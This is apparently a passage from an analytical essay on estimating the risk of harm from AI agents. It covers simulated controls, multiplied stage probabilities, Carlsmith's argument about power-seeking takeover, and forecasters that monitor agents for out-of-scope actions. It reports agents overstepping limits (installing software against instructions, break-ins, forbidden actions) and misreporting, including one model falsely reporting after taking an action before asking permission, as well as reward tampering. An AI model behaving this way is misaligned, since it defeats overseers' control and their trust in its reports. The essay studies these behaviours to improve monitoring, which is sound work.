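For example, the equation for reward hacking is x = −3.0 + 1.7 × capability + 1.3 × reward pressure + 1.1 × task difficulty. With the average inputs (0.625, 0.57 and 0.57), x is about −0.57. The logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns this into a probability of 36 per cent.

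In the simulation, incidents occurred in 2.5 per cent of runs with weak controls, 1.9 per cent with strong network isolation alone, 1.1 per cent with strong monitoring alone, and 0.3 per cent with all four controls strong. Ozer and colleagues conclude that layered controls work better than any single one because protection compounds along the chain.

None of the inputs comes from data. Ozer and colleagues say that every parameter is a modelling assumption, and that readers should compare the sets of controls rather than treat the percentages as forecasts. Their 95 per cent interval of 2.4 to 2.6 per cent for weak controls reflects only the randomness of the simulation. Running the simulation for longer would narrow the interval but provide no new information about AI agents.

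The comparisons depend on the assumptions too. Monitoring ranks above isolation largely because it appears in two of the five equations and isolation in only one. If monitoring helped detection half as much and did not shorten persistence, isolation would rank higher in the calculation with average inputs. Capability has the strongest correlation with incidents, but it appears in four of the equations. The abstract lists weak authorisation among the strongest influences, although the study's ranking puts it last, with a correlation too small to distinguish from zero.

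To test the results, Ozer and colleagues changed every coefficient at random by up to 25 per cent, 300 times. Layered controls had the lowest rate and weak controls the highest every time. This was almost guaranteed, because a stronger control always lowers the probability in the equations, changes of that size cannot reverse the effect, and the layered set has the strongest version of all four controls. A harder test would change which inputs affect which events, or add a route to harm that skips one of the five events. For instance, the university laboratory's agent installed software against instructions when it had no score to raise.

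The study also compares its rates with those of Denison and colleagues, whose models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14 per cent). The simulated rate with weak controls is 18 times higher, but the study acknowledges that the two figures measure different things, so the comparison does little to support the model.

The model is more useful as a list of things to measure. Investigators could estimate each of its conditional probabilities from logs, as they would estimate hazards. Ozer and colleagues propose estimating these probabilities from controlled exercises and anonymised incident data.

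Assumed numbers can also decide which safeguard looks best. In their example of the trading firm Knight Capital, Srivastava and Sah estimate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing to $45 million. For the first figure, they assume that a failure under better oversight would lead to harm 15 per cent of the time. If they had assumed 8 per cent, the loss would be $39 million, and oversight would look better than testing.

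### When multiplying is correct

Multiplying the probabilities of stages is exact if each one is conditional on all the earlier stages:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

Multiplying five stage probabilities of 0.5 gives 3 per cent, and multiplying five of 0.8 gives 33 per cent. Two people whose estimates differ by a seemingly modest amount at each stage can therefore differ tenfold on the probability of the outcome.

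A more serious error is to multiply the average pass rates for each stage without accounting for which runs get that far. Suppose half of all runs pass each of five stages with probability 0.9, perhaps because the agent is persistent, and the other half pass each with probability 0.1. Averaged over all runs, the pass rate at each stage is 0.5, which suggests that 3 per cent of runs pass all five. In fact, 59 per cent of the first half do (0.9^5) and almost none of the second half, so the overall figure is 30 per cent.

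The formula gives the right answer if the conditional probabilities are right. After the first stage, nine in ten of the remaining runs are persistent ones, so 82 per cent of the remaining runs pass the second stage. The rates for the later stages are 89, 90 and 90 per cent, and multiplying all five rates gives 30 per cent again. The same capable agents also tend to get through several stages in the simulation, which is one reason why it produced 2.5 per cent with weak controls when the average inputs give 2.1 per cent.

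Dependence between stages can also lower the overall probability. If an alarm at the first stage leads the operator to tighten the controls, the later stages will be harder than average for the runs that passed the first.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument about AI that multiplies probabilities is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of the world. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

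| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
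| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He also called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. He thought this added only a percentage point or two.

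He states openly in his report that the stages depend on one another, but he had no cases from which to calculate the conditional probabilities. Nobody can observe many societies reaching the fourth premise and count how many go on to the fifth. The probabilities have to come from judgement, and the main objection concerns how people make such judgements.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the objection its name in a discussion of the 2016 American election. According to the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, the statistician Nate Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. A 50 per cent chance at each of the remaining two would have given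 him a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but the prediction-market estimate was 75 per cent.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in full. It has three parts:

1. People multiply absolute probabilities when they need conditional ones. Even those who know the difference adjust too little, because imagining that a candidate has won four contests changes their minds less than seeing it happen.
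2. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat some stages as necessary when they are not.
3. They prefer middling probabilities. Anyone can then make an event look unlikely by listing more stages, and a sceptic has a motive to do so.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not use the method at all, but the Trump case does not support so strong a conclusion. The wiki entry acknowledges that Silver's low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. Silver's clearer mistake was implying that a candidate who had already won four times would still have only even chances.

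Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two, so Soares suspects that it came from the number of steps.

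Soares also tested himself. He reached 77 per cent with a three-premise version of the argument and 69 per cent with six premises and quick guesses, even though he was on guard against the effect he was describing. This is one person's attempt, but it supports the claim that splitting an argument into more premises lowers the final probability. Carlsmith reported about 5 per cent for his own three-premise version, which is weak evidence against the claim because he had deliberately made it agree with his longer version.

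Defenders of the method concede part of this. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as one of his bad examples. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional from the start, but he agreed that it is hard to imagine that several surprising steps have happened and adjust the later probabilities enough. In an early version of his estimate, the categories for "other" problems together implied a 75 per cent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He still thought that going through the steps helps people notice problems they would otherwise forget. He pointed to businesses that forecast sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each step. Those businesses have an advantage over Carlsmith because they can count the customers at every step.

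Carlsmith replied that some outcomes really do need several things to go right or wrong. For example, nobody should give a high probability to a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Putting everything into one premise can also hide how much an outcome requires. If a common cause links the stages, he suggested making that cause a premise. In the Trump example, the premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. In the example with two kinds of run, an estimator would first ask how likely the agent is to be persistent, then how likely a persistent agent is to pass each stage.

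Soares recommends that forecasters also write the opposite outcome as a chain. For example, humanity's survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and careful researchers. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent makes survival look unlikely too, at about 22 per cent. Carlsmith objected that humanity could survive even if some of these conditions fail. The same objection applies to some chains that lead to harm, so the exercise is a good way to find out which steps an argument needs.

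The fallacy is therefore mainly a claim about bias in guessed probabilities, and neither side gives more than a few examples of how large that bias is. Accounts of individual runs can avoid much of the bias, since an investigator with complete logs can count how many runs that reached one stage went on to the next. But the second part of Yudkowsky's diagnosis still applies, because multiplying the stage probabilities leaves out runs that reach harm by a route outside the account.

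### Predicting cases that nobody has seen yet

Anyone can adjust an account until it fits the incidents it came from. Forecasting new cases is harder to fake, and a test of this kind would need five steps:

1. The researchers fix the stages, the coding rules, the outcome, and the point in a run at which they will make each forecast, and they publish all of this with a date.
2. They collect runs from a later period by a rule that ignores the stages. They include harmless runs, or a random sample of them with a known sampling rate.
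3. A coder who does not know how the runs ended assigns each one a stage at the fixed point. Earlier data then supply the probability of harm for that stage.
4. When the endings are known, the researchers score the forecasts. The Brier score, a common choice, is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.
5. They compare the score with that of a simpler rule that uses the same events but ignores their order.

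Without the fifth step, an account could get credit for information that any list of warning signs would contain. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new runs include both a blocked task and an out-of-scope attempt, and that these 50 include all 20 harmful runs. The block came first in 25 of the 50, and the attempt came first in the other 25. Based on earlier data, the stage account gives each of the 50 runs a 72 per cent chance of harm if the block came first and an 8 per cent chance if the attempt did. The simpler rule gives all 50 a 40 per cent chance. Both give every other run a zero chance.

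| Forecasting rule | Brier score if 18 and 2 runs end in harm | Brier score if 10 and 10 do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every run | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 40% for runs with both events, in any order | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| 72% if the block came first, 8% if the attempt did | 0.0069 | 0.0171 |

In the first case the order matters, and the stage account predicts clearly better than the simple rule. In the second case the order doesn't matter, and the stage account predicts worse than the simple rule but still better than a constant forecast of 2 per cent. A researcher who compared it only with the constant forecast would report a success in both cases.

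The simpler rule could also be a program trained on past runs, with no theory of stages. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes such a program for benchmark tasks. It learns from step-by-step records of finished runs, predicts partway through a new run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once its confidence is high enough. It predicts task success, not harm, but a similar program for out-of-scope actions would be hard for a stage account to beat. A stage account that only matched it would still have the advantage that people can understand its warnings.

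A brief search of the preprint literature found no stage-based account of harm by AI systems that has passed such a test. Lemieux and Abouzeid do not claim to have run one. They describe their propositions as "plausibility probes", preliminary checks on whether a theory is worth a full test, not as hypotheses to confirm or falsify. Their account could still be used to make forecasts. For instance, it implies that among agents with blocked tasks, those that can access a leaked password will go out of scope more often than those that cannot.

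The closest published test concerns single steps. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave agents pairs of simulated office tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one fact, such as a line of policy, that determined whether an action was permitted. They used development runs to build a forecaster that reads the numbers inside the model as it works. They froze the forecaster, registered their tests in advance, and applied it to new scenarios.

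The forecasts were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that the forecaster gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect forecaster gives 1. Just after the agent had read the deciding fact, AUROC was 0.58, slightly higher than for forecasters that read only text. Just before the agent acted, it was 0.94. Early warnings were much less accurate than late ones, which leave an operator little time to respond.

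Even the 0.94 score did not beat simpler methods, since an ordinary text classifier did about as well and a language model that read the agent's reasoning did slightly better. Fayyazi and colleagues report these comparisons as failed tests. Without them, the 0.94 score would have looked like strong support for reading a model's internal state at that point.

One of their results does concern an ordered pair of events. Some agents took a forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. In 1,081 new violations, 70 per cent of the agents that did this went on to give a false report, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Much of the gap comes from one model, Muse, which often asked afterwards and gave a false report in about 70 per cent of cases whether or not it had asked. After adjusting for model and type of task, the risk of a false report was still 2.8 times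 as high when an agent asked afterwards. A later request for permission is a useful warning sign in these simulations, though less useful than it appears before the adjustment.

### Why alarms for rare harms are mostly false

Even a good forecaster can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In simulations, the forecaster of Fayyazi and colleagues flagged 84 to 98 per cent of violations just before they happened, but also 7 to 14 per cent of permitted actions of the same kind. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins among 141,006 runs. If each of those runs contained one action for the forecaster to judge, and it worked as well there as in the simulations, at its best it would flag the three break-ins and about 9,900 harmless runs. At its worst, it would flag about 19,700 harmless runs and might miss a break-in.

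The number of false alarms depends mostly on the harmless runs because there are so many of them. In the next table, 100 of a million runs (1 in 10,000) end in harm, and the alarm catches 90 of those 100.

| Share of harmless runs flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |

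Catching all 100 harmful runs would barely change the last column, but each tenfold cut in the number of harmless runs flagged improves it almost tenfold, until most alarms are real. Someone who concludes that a flagged run is probably harmful because the alarm catches 90 per cent of harmful runs has ignored how rare harm is. The lecture notes *Common mistakes in conditional logic* call this the base rate fallacy.

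When an alarm judges every action, false alarms become more likely in longer runs. If it wrongly flags 7 per cent of permitted actions and its errors are independent, a harmless run with 20 such actions has a 77 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

The limit then becomes how many alarms people can read. If 0.09 per cent of alarms were real and people read 50 a week at random, about as many as Anthropic's staff read, they would find a real one about every 22 weeks.

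Stages might help here, because each further step a run takes is more evidence of harm. Suppose each step occurs in 90 per cent of harmful runs and 10 per cent of harmless ones, independently of the others. Each step then multiplies the odds of harm by 9. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the probability of harm is 0.8 per cent after two steps, 7 per cent after three and 40 per cent after four. As with multiplied guesses, the difficulty is assuming independence. A persistent but harmless agent may take all four steps for the same reason, in which case the fourth adds little evidence beyond the third.

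An operator can also make each alarm less disruptive. One version of Fayyazi and colleagues' safeguard redirected the agent at the first flag and asked an approver at later ones, instead of ending the run. With one model, this cut violations from 70 to 9 per cent in cases where the agent had been about to break a rule, and the agent still completed its permitted work. Someone still has to answer the approval requests, including those raised by false alarms.

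Rarity also makes the forecasts hard to test. If 1 run in 10,000 ends in harm, researchers need about 200,000 runs to expect 20 harmful ones, and a rule that always predicts "no harm" will be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Researchers can get results sooner by forecasting out-of-scope attempts, including blocked ones, because attempts happen far more often than harm. But an account that forecasts attempts well may not predict which of them succeed.
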